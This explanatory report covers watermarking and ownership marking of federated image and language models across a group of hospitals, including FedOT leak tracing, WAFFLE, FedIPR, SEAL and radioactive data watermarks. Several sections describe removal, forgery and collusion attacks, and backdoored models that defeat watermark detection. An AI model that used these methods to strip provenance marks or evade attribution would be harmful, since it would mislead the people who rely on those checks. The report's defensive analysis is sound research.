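A longer distillation also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into a GPT-2 model using either 40 million or about 9 billion tokens, then fine-tuned both versions on unmarked text for 2,500 steps. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate after fine-tuning on general web text was 47% for the short distillation and 63% for the long one. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the rates were 48% and 81%. Distillation on this scale would take a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights, and the watermark would still fade.

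### The legal duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The code is voluntary. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), its final version calls for a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens and softens the requirements for marking at the level of the model. The law does not clearly settle who is responsible in a federation. The Commission states that the duty falls only on providers of AI systems, not on those who just supply a model. If each hospital offered the chatbot under its own name, each would probably have to mark its own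 output. When several organisations develop a general-purpose model together, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium, according to the summary in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #27*. Those guidelines cover the separate duties of model providers, so they are only an analogy for the duty to mark text.

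## Watermarks in generated images, and tracing a leaked federated image model

The hospitals' image generator produces synthetic photographs of skin conditions. If such photographs appeared in an advertisement for a fake cure, the hospitals would want to know whether their model had made them and, if so, whose copy was used. They could put a watermark in the finished image, in the decoder that turns latents into pixels, or in the random noise from which generation starts. Anyone who has the weights can avoid all three, but a federated method called FedOT tries to make the decoder watermark harder to avoid.

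### Marking the finished picture

The simplest way to watermark a picture is to pass it through a separate network that changes the pixels slightly, as Google's SynthID does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes training two networks together, one to add the mark and one to detect it. During training, the software crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked pictures before detection, so the networks learn to produce and detect marks that survive everyday editing. A limit on the difference between the marked and original pictures keeps the mark invisible. A stronger mark survives more editing and can carry more information, but people are more likely to notice it.

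Google chose this design because it works with any image generator, so one detector can cover all the company's models. Its drawback is that it slightly alters every picture. To check that the changes are invisible, the developers compare marked and unmarked versions side by side and try to pick out the marked one. They want to be right only 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing.

SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. OpenAI began adding it to images that month. Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026).

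The absence of a mark proves little. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that very simple pictures and small edits may not carry a detectable mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that its checking tool gives no verdict when it finds nothing, because somebody may have stripped the mark. Positive results can also be doubtful. Two weeks after the public launch of Google's detector, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

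A hospital that holds the generator's weights can skip the watermarking step. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that doing this in the open-source version of Stable Diffusion requires changing only one line of code.

### Training the mark into the decoder

Stable Signature avoids the separate step by changing the generator's decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same string of bits. Fernandez and colleagues first train one network to hide bits in pictures and another, the extractor, to read them. They then discard the first network and fine-tune the decoder to make the chosen string readable by the extractor in every picture, while keeping the picture looking the same as one from the original decoder. Fine-tuning takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor, and it leaves the denoising network unchanged.

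To test a picture, the owner counts how many of the extracted bits match the string. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match half the time by chance, so the probability that at least $\tau$ of *k* bits match is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{j=\tau}^{k}\binom{k}{j}$$

With 48 bits and a threshold of 41 matching bits, the risk of a false match is about 3 in 10 million. If the owner gives *N* users a copy each, with a different string in every decoder, the owner can also use the test to identify whose copy made a picture. This makes the risk of a false match about *N* times higher, because the owner compares the picture with *N* strings. For 1,000 copies, a threshold of 44 keeps the total risk below one in a million.

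The mark survives a fair amount of editing. At a threshold that should wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion, the test detected 99% of unedited marked pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed. With 100,000 copies of the model in circulation, the researchers estimated that they could trace 98% of unedited pictures to the right user, but only 40% after the combined edits.

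One advantage of decoder watermarks in federated learning is that clients normally train only the denoising network, so averaging doesn't alter the watermark and it doesn't have to survive further training. But a dishonest hospital can replace the watermarked decoder with a clean public one, which will work just as well if the latents haven't changed.

### Setting the mark in the starting noise

The third approach controls the random noise from which the model generates a picture and leaves all the weights unchanged. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known versions. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of concentric rings into the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading divides the range of possible noise values into regions that stand for bits.

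In the simplest form of Gaussian Shading, a positive value in the starting noise stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. To encode 1, 0, 1, the software might draw the random sizes 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, then make the second one negative to get 0.3, −1.2 and 0.7. If the bits look random, the result has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so the watermark doesn't lower the quality of the picture. Gowal and colleagues caution that watermarks of this general kind can still make a model's pictures less varied, which is hard to measure.

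To find the mark, the detector converts the picture back into a latent and runs the denoising process in reverse to estimate the starting noise. It then looks for the rings or reads the bits. This takes much more computation than running a small detector network. It also requires a model similar to the one that made the picture, which is difficult in a federation whose denoising network changes every round. *FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) rejects noise watermarks for this reason.

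A dishonest hospital can leave out a noise watermark even more easily than a decoder watermark, because it can start from ordinary random noise.

### Removing and forging image watermarks

Outsiders who have only the pictures can also attack the watermark. Cao and colleagues attacked nine watermarks of all three kinds and reduced the share of correctly read bits to 53% on average, where guessing would give 50%. They also evaded SynthID on all their test pictures, which still looked good.

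Other removal methods are less reliable. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two that regenerate the picture with another model. One removed the watermark from 2 of 186 pictures and the other from 334 of 500. Both left traces of their own that a trained detector could find. These traces could show the hospitals that someone had tampered with a picture, but not which model had made it.

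Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) attributes this to the similarity between adding and removing watermarks, since a network that learns to add one without visibly changing the image also learns much of what it needs to remove one. The last person to watermark an image may then appear to be its author.

Forgery is a particular problem for noise watermarks. According to *CSGuard* (2026), an attacker can estimate the starting noise of one genuine picture and reuse it to generate a different one, without access to the original model. The detector then attributes the new picture to whoever made the first. If the hospitals published a marked skin photograph, a stranger could use it to make a fake that seemed to come from them. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) describes other attacks that need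 only one marked picture. *PGID* (2026) proposes a more careful way of estimating the starting noise and reports that it can resist forgery and recover marks that an attacker has obscured.

A backdoor can defeat a watermark too. In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026), a malicious user adds a trigger to a watermarked picture, and a backdoored model makes the picture escape detection. This reduces the picture's quality less than the removal attacks used for comparison. Noise watermarks are at risk because the detector has to run parts of an image model. The hospitals could reduce this risk by running detection with components from a source they trust.

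### How FedOT marks each client's copy

None of these watermarks, used in the ordinary way, would show which of the ten hospitals had leaked the shared model. FedOT adapts Stable Signature to trace such leaks by giving each client a decoder with its own 48-bit string. The first 16 bits are the same for every client and identify the federation, and the other 32 identify the client.

The procedure has four steps:

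1. The server alters the autoencoder so that it uses a new kind of latent, which discourages clients from replacing the decoder.
2. It makes a copy of the model for each client and trains that client's string into the decoder.
3. The clients train the denoising network on their own pictures. In each round they upload this network and some generated samples. The server checks the samples for watermarks and averages the networks.
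4. If a suspicious picture appears later, the server reads its 48 bits. It checks the first 16 against the federation's string and, if enough of them match, names the client whose 32 bits match best.

The server chooses client strings that differ from one another as much as possible. In simulations, this prevented collisions between strings for up to 1,000 clients. Marking a decoder takes about five minutes and happens once per client. The server alters the autoencoder once for the whole federation, which took about 24 hours on four graphics cards.

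Cheng and colleagues tested FedOT with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, in most experiments, five simulated clients. Detection rates were similar with 10 and 20 clients, and when the clients had different mixtures of data. This is expected, because the watermark is in a part of the model that the clients don't train or average.

### The chance of accusing the wrong hospital

If all 16 shared bits had to match, one in $2^{16}$ (65,536) unrelated pictures would pass the first check by chance. But in the version of FedOT that its designers prefer, the extractor read only 94.7% of the shared bits correctly in the federation's own pictures. If the errors were independent, it would read all 16 correctly in only about 42% of those pictures.

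FedOT therefore requires only 69% of the bits to match. For 16 bits, this means at least 12. If each bit of an unrelated picture is like a fair coin toss, the chance of a false match is

$$\frac{\binom{16}{12}+\binom{16}{13}+\binom{16}{14}+\binom{16}{15}+\binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}} = \frac{2{,}517}{65{,}536} \approx 3.8\%$$

Cheng and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. They may have measured it on all 48 bits, where a 69% threshold requires 34 matches and the same calculation gives 0.28%. Before relying on the test, the hospitals should measure the rate for the 16 shared bits on pictures from other sources.

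They could require 15 matches, which would lower the chance to about 0.03%, but they would miss more edited pictures. After the pictures were cropped and brightened, the extractor read about 78% of all bits correctly, an average of 12.4 out of 16, which is barely enough to pass the lower threshold.

The second check has no minimum score, so it always picks the closest client and will link any unrelated picture that passes the first check to one of the hospitals. Even among genuine pictures, it linked 1.88% to the wrong client in a test with 1,000 pictures from each of the five clients. The hospitals would need several pictures, and preferably a minimum score for the 32 client bits, before accusing anyone. Stable Signature had no false accusations in its tracing tests because it required a much closer match.

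### Making a clean decoder unusable

FedOT trains the denoising network on altered latents that a public decoder will reconstruct incorrectly. Otherwise, a thief could remove FedOT's watermark by replacing the model's decoder with a public one and lose almost no image quality.

To do this, the server first retrains the encoder while the original decoder stays fixed. It then freezes the new encoder and trains the decoder to turn the new latents back into normal pictures. When the clients train the denoising network, it gradually learns to produce the new kind of latent. There are three versions:

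- **Translation** shifts every number in the latent by the same amount. With a shift of 11, a latent of (0.5, −1) becomes (11.5, 10).
- **Mirror** reverses the signs, so (0.5, −1) becomes (−0.5, 1).
- **Negative** trains the encoder to produce latents that the original decoder would turn into a photographic negative, with dark and light reversed.

The researchers also tried adding random noise to the latents, but this badly damaged the pictures even without an attack.

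The table shows what happened when an attacker replaced the decoder. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Bit accuracy is the share of the 48 bits that the extractor read correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version | FID before | FID after | Bit accuracy before | Bit accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
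| Stable Signature, original latents | 16.4 | 16.3 | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| FedOT, original latents | 16.7 | 17.1 | 97.2% | 49.4% |
| FedOT, translation by 11 | 22.4 | 92.5 | 95.0% | 47.5% |
| FedOT, mirror | 21.5 | 70.6 | 92.6% | 52.2% |
| FedOT, negative | 20.4 | 40.5 | 92.2% | 52.4% |

Replacing the decoder removed the watermark in every case. FedOT doesn't prevent this, but it makes the resulting pictures worse. Cheng and colleagues count the attack as a failure if the FID rises above 22.99, the score of Stable Diffusion before the clients fine-tuned it. Above that score, a thief would get better pictures from the free public model. The attack fails by this standard against all three versions in the table, and the researchers prefer the negative version because it had the best image quality before the attack.

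This protection removes much of the benefit of federated training. With the original latents, training improved the FID by 6.3 points, from 22.99 to 16.7. The negative version kept 2.6 points of this gain, the mirror version 1.5 and the translation version only 0.6. All three also matched their prompts slightly less well than the untrained public model.

Results were worse on a second dataset, Flickr30K. The public model had an FID of 22.1 before training, and the three protected versions scored between 27.7 and 28.3 afterwards. Training with the original latents didn't improve the FID either, so the altered latents aren't the only cause, but they made it worse by more than 4 points.

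The translation version is also sensitive to the size of the shift. With a shift of 5, the FID after the attack was 20.7 on the main dataset, so the thief would still have a better model than the public one. On Flickr30K, with the same shift, the thief's pictures were better than the protected model's, with an FID of 24.4 compared with 27.8.

### Undoing the protection

A thief who replaces the decoder might also try to reverse the change to the latents. The negative version is easy to notice because the stolen model's pictures look like photographic negatives. When the researchers inverted the colours, the FID fell from 40.5 to 25.1 and the pictures matched their prompts as well as before the attack. In the mirror version, an attacker who knew about the reversed signs could lower the FID from 70.6 to 23.9. The watermark stayed undetectable in both cases.

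These scores are only slightly worse than the limit of 22.99, which may be too generous to the defence because it assumes that a thief could use the public model instead. The hospitals' model would be valuable because it can draw skin conditions that the public model draws badly or not at all, so a thief might accept a small loss of general image quality.

FedOT also relies on the clients not knowing how the server changed the latents. This would be hard to keep secret, because each client needs the altered encoder for training and could compare its output with the public version's.

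Cheng and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning the marked parts of the model on clean pictures. After 300 passes through the data, image quality had worsened, with the FID rising from below 22 to above 26, but they do not report how many bits the extractor could still read. They also did not test whether a thief could retrain the stolen denoising network to work with a clean decoder. This may be the most important gap in the evidence, because the network originally worked with such a decoder and might relearn the old latents quickly.

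### When several clients collude

Hospitals that collude can hide which of them leaked the model by averaging their decoders. When two clients did this, the extractor still read 95.4% of the shared bits correctly, so the federation could recognise its model. But each colluding client's own bits matched only about 68% of the time, compared with around 90% before averaging. With three clients, the match rate for their own bits was between 58% and 68%. Image quality hardly changed.

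Averaging should produce roughly this drop to 68%. Two clients' 32-bit strings agree in about half of their positions, and the averaged decoder keeps those bits. In the other half, the two marks conflict, and the extracted bit matches each client's about half the time. If the extractor reads the agreed bits with 90% accuracy, each client's overall match is about (90% + 50%) / 2, or 70%.

An innocent hospital's string should match about 16 of the 32 bits by chance, while those of the two colluding hospitals match about 22. The hospitals might therefore notice that two members scored unusually high, but the normal FedOT test would name only one of them. A score of 22 would also be weak evidence among ten hospitals, because with only 32 bits, an innocent hospital has about a 2.5% chance of matching 22 or more. Cheng and colleagues leave identifying colluding clients to future work.

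### What FedOT requires from the server and clients

FedOT assumes that the server is honest. The server knows every client's string and makes every decoder, so it could generate a picture with one hospital's decoder and blame that hospital for a leak. Tracing also identifies only whose copy of the model made a picture, so it can't distinguish a hospital that sold its model from one whose model was stolen.

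The clients must also upload generated samples during training. This could expose the hospitals' patients, because an image model sometimes reproduces its training pictures, which here would be patient photographs. The check also has limited value against a dishonest hospital, which could generate the requested samples with the marked decoder and leak the model with another one.

FedOT should otherwise be compatible with secure aggregation, because the server puts the marks into the decoders before training starts and needs only the average of the clients' denoising networks. However, the clients in these experiments trained the whole denoising network. If a federation trained only LoRA adapters, they would have to learn the altered latents as well as the clients' pictures, and it is unclear whether small adapters could do both.

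## Ownership marks in jointly trained weights

FedOT traces a leaked image generator through the pictures it makes. To prove that a chatbot on sale is their model, the hospitals would need a mark in its weights or behaviour. All ten helped train the model, so each may want its own mark.

### Bits in the weights and secret questions

One kind of mark is a string of bits stored in chosen weights. The owner keeps a secret matrix and uses each column to compute a weighted sum of those weights, whose sign gives one bit. If the weights are (0.5, 1.2, −0.3) and a column is (1, −1, 2), the sum is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.3, and a negative sum stands for 0. To store a 1 instead, the owner adds a penalty to the training objective that pushes the sum above zero. An unrelated model should match about half the bits. Reading the bits requires the weights, and a company that sells access to a chatbot would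 not hand those over.

The other kind of ownership mark is a set of secret questions with prearranged answers, which the owner can check through the model's normal interface. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) treats such a mark and a malicious backdoor as the same technique used for different purposes.

Chance matches are easy to rule out. If a classifier has ten labels and the owner has 100 secret pictures, an unrelated model should give the prearranged label for about ten of them. The probability that it does so for 47 or more is below one in 10 billion billion.

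### WAFFLE: the server renews the mark

In *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020), a trusted server adds the mark. The server has no training data, so it makes 100 pictures of random noise and adds a distinctive pattern for each label. It trains the starting model on these pictures, then trains the shared model on them again after every averaging step.

Having the server mark the model only once, before the first round, did not work. The final model recognised about 27% of the secret pictures in a handwriting task and 15% in a task with small photographs. Marking only the final model would leave every client with an unmarked copy from the round before, which would be nearly as good.

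The inherited backdoors of Li, Wang and colleagues lasted much better in federated training. One likely reason is that WAFFLE started from random weights, which training had to change substantially. A mark in a pretrained base model would probably fade more slowly, especially if the hospitals froze the base weights and trained only LoRA adapters.

WAFFLE added about 3% to the computation and lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points in its own tests. But Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, found that it reduced accuracy from 86–90% to 21–33% in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals according to the statistics of the data. Accuracy fell because noise pictures have very different statistics from real ones.

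To add a mark, the server also has to be able to read the model. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, point out that it can't if the clients use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine their updates without decrypting them. The clients then have to add the mark themselves. The hospitals would face the same problem with EIFL, which keeps the finished model from the server to prevent tampering.

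### FedIPR: every client adds its own mark

In *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021), each client trains its own secret bits and trigger images into the shared model. These marks can conflict. If two clients use the same column of a secret matrix and one tries to embed a 0 where the other tries to embed a 1, no set of weights can satisfy both.

Separate random matrices avoid this direct conflict, but the weights have limited room. Each bit requires one weighted sum to be positive or negative. If *K* clients each add *N* bits to the same *M* weights, there are *KN* such requirements. When *KN* is no larger than *M* and the columns are independent, some set of weights satisfies them all, just as a system of independent equations has a solution if there are at least as many unknowns as equations. When *KN* is larger, FedIPR's theorem guarantees that some set of weights gets at least this share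 of the bits right:

$$\frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

The guarantee equals *M* correct bits plus half of the remaining bits. For example, if ten hospitals each add 100 bits to the same 600 weights, the guarantee is 600 + 200 = 800 correct bits out of 1,000, or 80%.

The table shows results for an image classifier with 896 available weights and ten clients with very different data. The guaranteed shares follow from the formula.

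| Bits per client | Total bits | Guaranteed share correct | Measured share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 94.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 64.9% | 77.0% |

Even the result in the last row is strong evidence of ownership, because a client would correctly recover about 231 of its 300 bits, more than nine standard deviations above the 150 expected by chance.

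The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and they may make the model worse at its main task. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) therefore defines capacity more practically, as the number of keys a model can hold before its performance drops by a set amount. In FedIPR's tests, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points, and the watermark bits caused most of the drop.

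FedIPR puts its bits in the normalisation layers, which a LoRA federation normally freezes. The hospitals could put the bits in the adapter matrices *A* and *B* instead, but a thief could scramble the bits without changing the model. If *B* = 2 and *A* = 3, replacing them with −2 and −3 reverses both signs but leaves the product at 6. A mark for an adapter should therefore depend on the product *BA*.

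### FedTracker: a fingerprint in every copy

A mark that is the same in every copy can't show which client leaked the model. FedTracker therefore uses one set of trigger pictures as a common mark for the whole federation and a separate fingerprint, usually 128 bits, for each client. In every round, the server trains the common mark into the averaged model, makes a copy for each client and writes that client's fingerprint into the copy's weights.

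To protect accuracy, the server keeps a running total of the changes from normal training. If a step towards the watermark would partly undo those changes, the server removes the conflicting part. For example, if normal training moves two weights in the direction (1, 0) and the watermark step is (−1, 2), the server uses (0, 2). The marked models' accuracy stayed within 1 point of the unmarked models' accuracy.

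For FedTracker, Shao and colleagues recommend that the total number of fingerprint bits exceed the number of weights that hold them, so that a leaked copy matches only one client's fingerprint. This is the opposite of FedIPR's capacity condition, which is meant to let all the marks fit into one model.

The table compares the three schemes. "Triggers recognised" is the share of secret pictures that received the prearranged label.

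| Scheme | Who adds the mark | Clients in detection tests | Models | Triggers recognised | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | Server | 100 | Image classifiers | 98.5–99.8% | – |
| FedIPR | Each client | 5–20 | Image classifiers and DistilBERT | 97.6–99.9% (images) | Nearly all bits correct when they fit |
| FedTracker | Server | 10–50 | Image classifiers | 80.7–99.9% | Every copy traced to the right client |

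None of these models generates text or images. DistilBERT only classified film reviews and judged whether a sentence answered a question. FedTracker's list of attacks also omits clients averaging their copies before leaking them, an attack that weakened the client marks in FedOT.

### Marks that look like attacks

If the hospitals are allowed to add secret triggers, a dishonest one can add a harmful backdoor and call it a watermark. Shao and colleagues give this as a reason to let only the server add marks, since the server can hardly monitor what clients put into the model.

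Filters against malicious updates can also weaken legitimate ownership marks. With ten clients and plain averaging, FedIPR's image classifier recognised 98.8% of the trigger pictures. The rate fell to 79.8% with Multi-Krum and 63.3% with the trimmed mean, both still far above the 10% expected by chance. At least 97.5% of the ownership mark's bits in the weights remained correct, so hospitals that use such filters would do better to rely on these bits when they can access the suspicious model's weights.

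Luo and Chow propose that the server accept every backdoor but make it harmless. Their method, Sanitizer, doesn't need to know which backdoors are marks and which are attacks:

1. The server makes each client's model forget its normal task and notes which parts change most. These parts are likely to contain the backdoor.
2. It reconstructs the trigger from this small part of the model, spreading the work over many rounds.
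3. It prunes the backdoor from the client's model before averaging.
4. After the last round, it teaches the shared model to respond to each trigger only on an artificial picture, such as a plain coloured background with the client's name.

A sticker on a real stop sign should then have no effect, but the client can still prove its contribution with the artificial picture. The separate backgrounds also prevent collisions between clients who chose similar triggers with different labels. Luo and Chow report near-perfect verification, using 85% less graphics memory than a simpler version that reconstructs every trigger in full each round.

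Sanitizer needs an honest server and some clean data. It also needs access to each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. Sanitizer would also be hard to adapt to the hospitals' chatbot. The server could tie each mark to a string of characters that no patient would type, but it would first have to reconstruct the original trigger, which is much harder without a fixed list of labels.

### Removing or avoiding a mark

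Tools for removing backdoors also work on trigger marks. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier choose a particular label, then trains the model to ignore it. In WAFFLE's photograph task, this reduced recognition of the secret pictures from about 100% to between 18% and 40%, below the 47% needed to prove ownership. When a single client out of 100 did this, the model lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy, which would make the stolen copy less valuable. The loss was only 5 to 7 points when ten clients pooled their data.

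Tekgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker with more than 10% of the training data could remove the mark without harming the model. They consider it unlikely that an attacker would hold that much in a federation of many devices. But if ten hospitals contribute equal amounts of data, each holds 10%, so a single dishonest hospital would be at the threshold.

A thief could also leave the mark in place and block the unusual pictures used to check for it. When the clients had similar data, one client could build a filter that caught 64% of WAFFLE's secret pictures and blocked only 0.8% of normal ones. The remaining 36% would not be enough to prove ownership. When the clients' data differed, the filter blocked 53% of normal pictures, which would make the service useless.

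The hospitals could erase their own mark while trying to clean the model. Clean fine-tuning removed most of Zhu and colleagues' clinic advertisement, and it would probably also weaken a mark triggered by a similarly natural question. Bits can last longer, depending on which layers hold them. In FedIPR, all the bits in the normalisation layers survived 50 passes of fine-tuning, but many in the convolution layers did not.

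### Rival claims

A thief can train a second mark into a stolen model and claim to own it. Tekgul and colleagues recommend recording each mark in a public, time-stamped register, so that the earlier entry prevails. The hospitals could register their marks together before the first round, which would also prevent one of them from claiming sole ownership later.

Anyone who has the weights may be able to forge an ownership mark without changing the model, by searching for a secret matrix that turns the weights into a chosen string of bits. Forgery has received little attention compared with removal, according to *FLClear* (2025).

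FedIPR's test of forged triggers is only partly reassuring. The forger made trigger pictures with a different model, and the real model gave the desired labels for only 9% to 11% of them, about what chance would produce. But a dishonest hospital has the real model and could search for pictures that already produce the labels it wants. Requiring proof that triggers were registered before training would expose this forgery, because the forger could not have known the final weights then.

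If the hospitals prove ownership by showing their secret questions to a court or a rival, others can then block those questions or retrain the model so it no longer gives the marked answers. *FedZKP* (2023) proposes a zero-knowledge proof for federated models, which would let an owner prove they know a valid mark without revealing it. Luo and Chow also describe FedSOV, which adds unforgeable digital signatures to FedIPR's marks.

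### Marks for large language models

In *SEAL*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish ownership watermarks from fingerprints, which identify a type of model by its existing behaviour. LLMmap, for example, can identify a model's version with fewer than ten questions. Such a fingerprint could show that a suspicious chatbot comes from the same public base model as the hospitals' chatbot, but it would not prove that the suspicious chatbot contains the hospitals' training, because anyone may use that base model.

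Instructional Fingerprinting adds a mark by fine-tuning the model on secret instructions and responses. Dai and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning and distillation often remove such marks because the secret responses are exceptions to the model's normal behaviour. The earlier backdoor experiments suggest that whether a mark survives depends heavily on its trigger, since backdoors with rare triggers can survive a lot of clean training.

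SEAL avoids exceptions by hiding bits in facts the model already knows. The owner picks a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and slightly edits the weights. The model still answers "France", but its internal representation of "Paris" now points in one of two secret directions, which stand for 0 and 1. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a representation of (0.2, 0.9) is closer to the second and gives a 1. A thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge will tend to keep the bits too.

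Dai and colleagues tested SEAL on six language models and stored up to 1,024 bits. They then changed the models by full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, distillation, compression and merging. On average, 0.95% of the bits were wrong when the owner could read the weights and 1.21% when the owner could only send queries. Error rates may be higher for some kinds of change. The query test also needs the model's scores for certain next tokens, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide.

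It is encouraging for federations that marks can survive merging, but these tests changed a model that had already been trained, whereas a federation alternates between training and averaging for many rounds. As with text watermarks, putting the mark in the frozen base model would keep it from being averaged, but a thief could then swap in an unmarked base.

### A mark inside the adapter

A different method, also named SEAL, marks the adapter itself. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, place a secret fixed matrix *C* between the two LoRA matrices during training, so the adapted weights are

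$$W' = W + BCA$$

Afterwards, the owner splits *C* into two factors and merges one into *B* and the other into *A*. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with *B* = 2, *C* = 6 and *A* = 0.5, their product would be 6. Splitting *C* into 2 × 3 would give a published adapter of 4 and 1.5, which has the same product and looks like any other adapter.

Knowing a suitable *C* is not enough to prove ownership, because a forger could also factor the product another way, such as 1 × 12 × 0.5. The owner therefore trains with two secret matrices, switching between them at random, and publishes only the adapter made with the first. To prove ownership, the owner shows that the model works about as well with the second. Someone who didn't train the adapter should find it hard to produce such a pair. However, the formal test only requires the two matrices to give different adapters, so a verifier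 should also reject pairs whose matrices are nearly identical.

The mark remained detectable until Oh and colleagues set 99.9% of the adapter's weights to zero, and it survived further fine-tuning in all four tests. Most tasks showed little or no loss of quality, but accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 63.1%.

Both SEAL methods assume a single owner who controls the training, and their main experiments do not use federated training. To use the adapter version, all the hospitals would have to train with the same two secret matrices. Averaging could then work as in ordinary federated LoRA, but every hospital would know the secrets and could claim to be the sole owner. The mark could help the federation prove ownership against an outsider, but it would not show which hospital had leaked the adapter.

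## Detecting watermarked training data in a federated model

A medical publisher might license its articles to one of the ten hospitals for reading but not for training. If the publisher had put a radioactive watermark in the articles beforehand, it could later test the hospitals' chatbot for traces of that watermark.

### How the test works

Before handing over the articles, the publisher uses a language model to rewrite them with a green-list watermark. A model that trains on the rewritten articles learns to predict each next token in them, so it picks up part of the preference for green tokens, even if it doesn't memorise any article.

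To test a model, the publisher feeds it the marked text and records which token it predicts at each position. The publisher then counts how many of these tokens are green, skipping repeated passages to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, a model that never saw the marked text should give about 2,500 green predictions out of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 43. If the hospitals' model gives 2,650, its count is 3.5 standard deviations above that average. The p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if the model had not trained on the marked text, is about 0.0003. No single answer would reveal a preference this slight (26.5% instead of 25%), but the test can detect it by pooling thousands of predictions.

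### The trace survives averaging

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, published in October 2025, tested whether the trace survives federated training. Two of 30 simulated clients trained on marked text, so about 6.6% of the data was watermarked. The server averaged the clients' updates as usual. The table shows the p-values after training. Before training, they were between 0.2 and 0.9, as expected for models that have not seen the marked text.

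| Size of the shared model | Web text | Instructions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| 160 million weights | 0.0013 | $1.6 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 410 million weights | $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-24}$ |

Averaging shrinks the marking clients' contribution to a fifteenth, but those clients push the model in a similar direction every round. Larger models and models trained on more marked text retained a stronger trace of the watermark. With nine marking clients instead of two, the p-value for the 160-million-weight model on web text fell from 0.0013 to $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

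These figures come from pooling the text of all the watermarking clients, who shared one key. When the two clients tested the 160-million-weight model separately, they found weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.04.

The scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which doesn't change word frequencies, left no detectable trace. The paper attributes this to the detector, which can't add up evidence from different texts. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, the same researchers found a very clear trace of a closely related scheme using a detector that can. A watermark can therefore be radioactive without making any word more common overall.

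### Strong robust aggregation

A server's operator might want to remove the trace, for example because they plan to use the model for something the data's owners have forbidden. The operator doesn't know the key but can look for updates that differ from the rest, as when defending against a backdoor.

Robust aggregation rules differ in how far they let unusual updates move the result. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, state the guarantee as

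$$\lVert F(U) - \mu_C \rVert \leq \beta \sqrt{\lVert \Sigma_C \rVert_2}$$

$F(U)$ is the server's combined update, and $\mu_C$ is the average of the clean clients' updates. $\lVert \Sigma_C \rVert_2$ is the variance of the clean updates along the direction where they vary most. If this variance is 4 and $\beta$ is 3, the combined update can be at most 6 away from the clean average.

For weak rules such as the median and the trimmed mean, $\beta$ can grow with the square root of the number of weights, so the bound for an adapter with 16,777,216 weights could be about 4,000 times looser than the bound for a single weight. For strong rules, $\beta$ stays roughly constant regardless of model size, so small shifts in many weights can't add up to a large error.

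The most practical strong rules work by iterative filtering. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes the updates furthest out in that direction, and repeats. Suppose a model has two weights, four clean clients send (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth sends (4, 4). The updates vary most along the diagonal, where the clean updates lie at 0.7 or −0.7 and the fifth lies at 5.7. Removing the fifth moves the average from (0.8, 0.8) to (0, 0) and cuts the largest variance from 5.5 to 0.5.

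Older versions of this method require advance knowledge of how much clean updates vary, and they are too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues' method, RandEigen, estimates the main direction from random projections of the updates, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights. It stops when the largest variance stabilizes, so it needs no preset threshold. In their tests, it was more than 300 times faster than the older method for vectors with over 8,000 values, and it reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

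RandEigen's guarantee applies only if fewer than one in twelve updates are corrupted. One dishonest hospital in a group of ten exceeds this limit, although RandEigen still worked in experiments with 20% of the updates corrupted.

### Filtering out the trace

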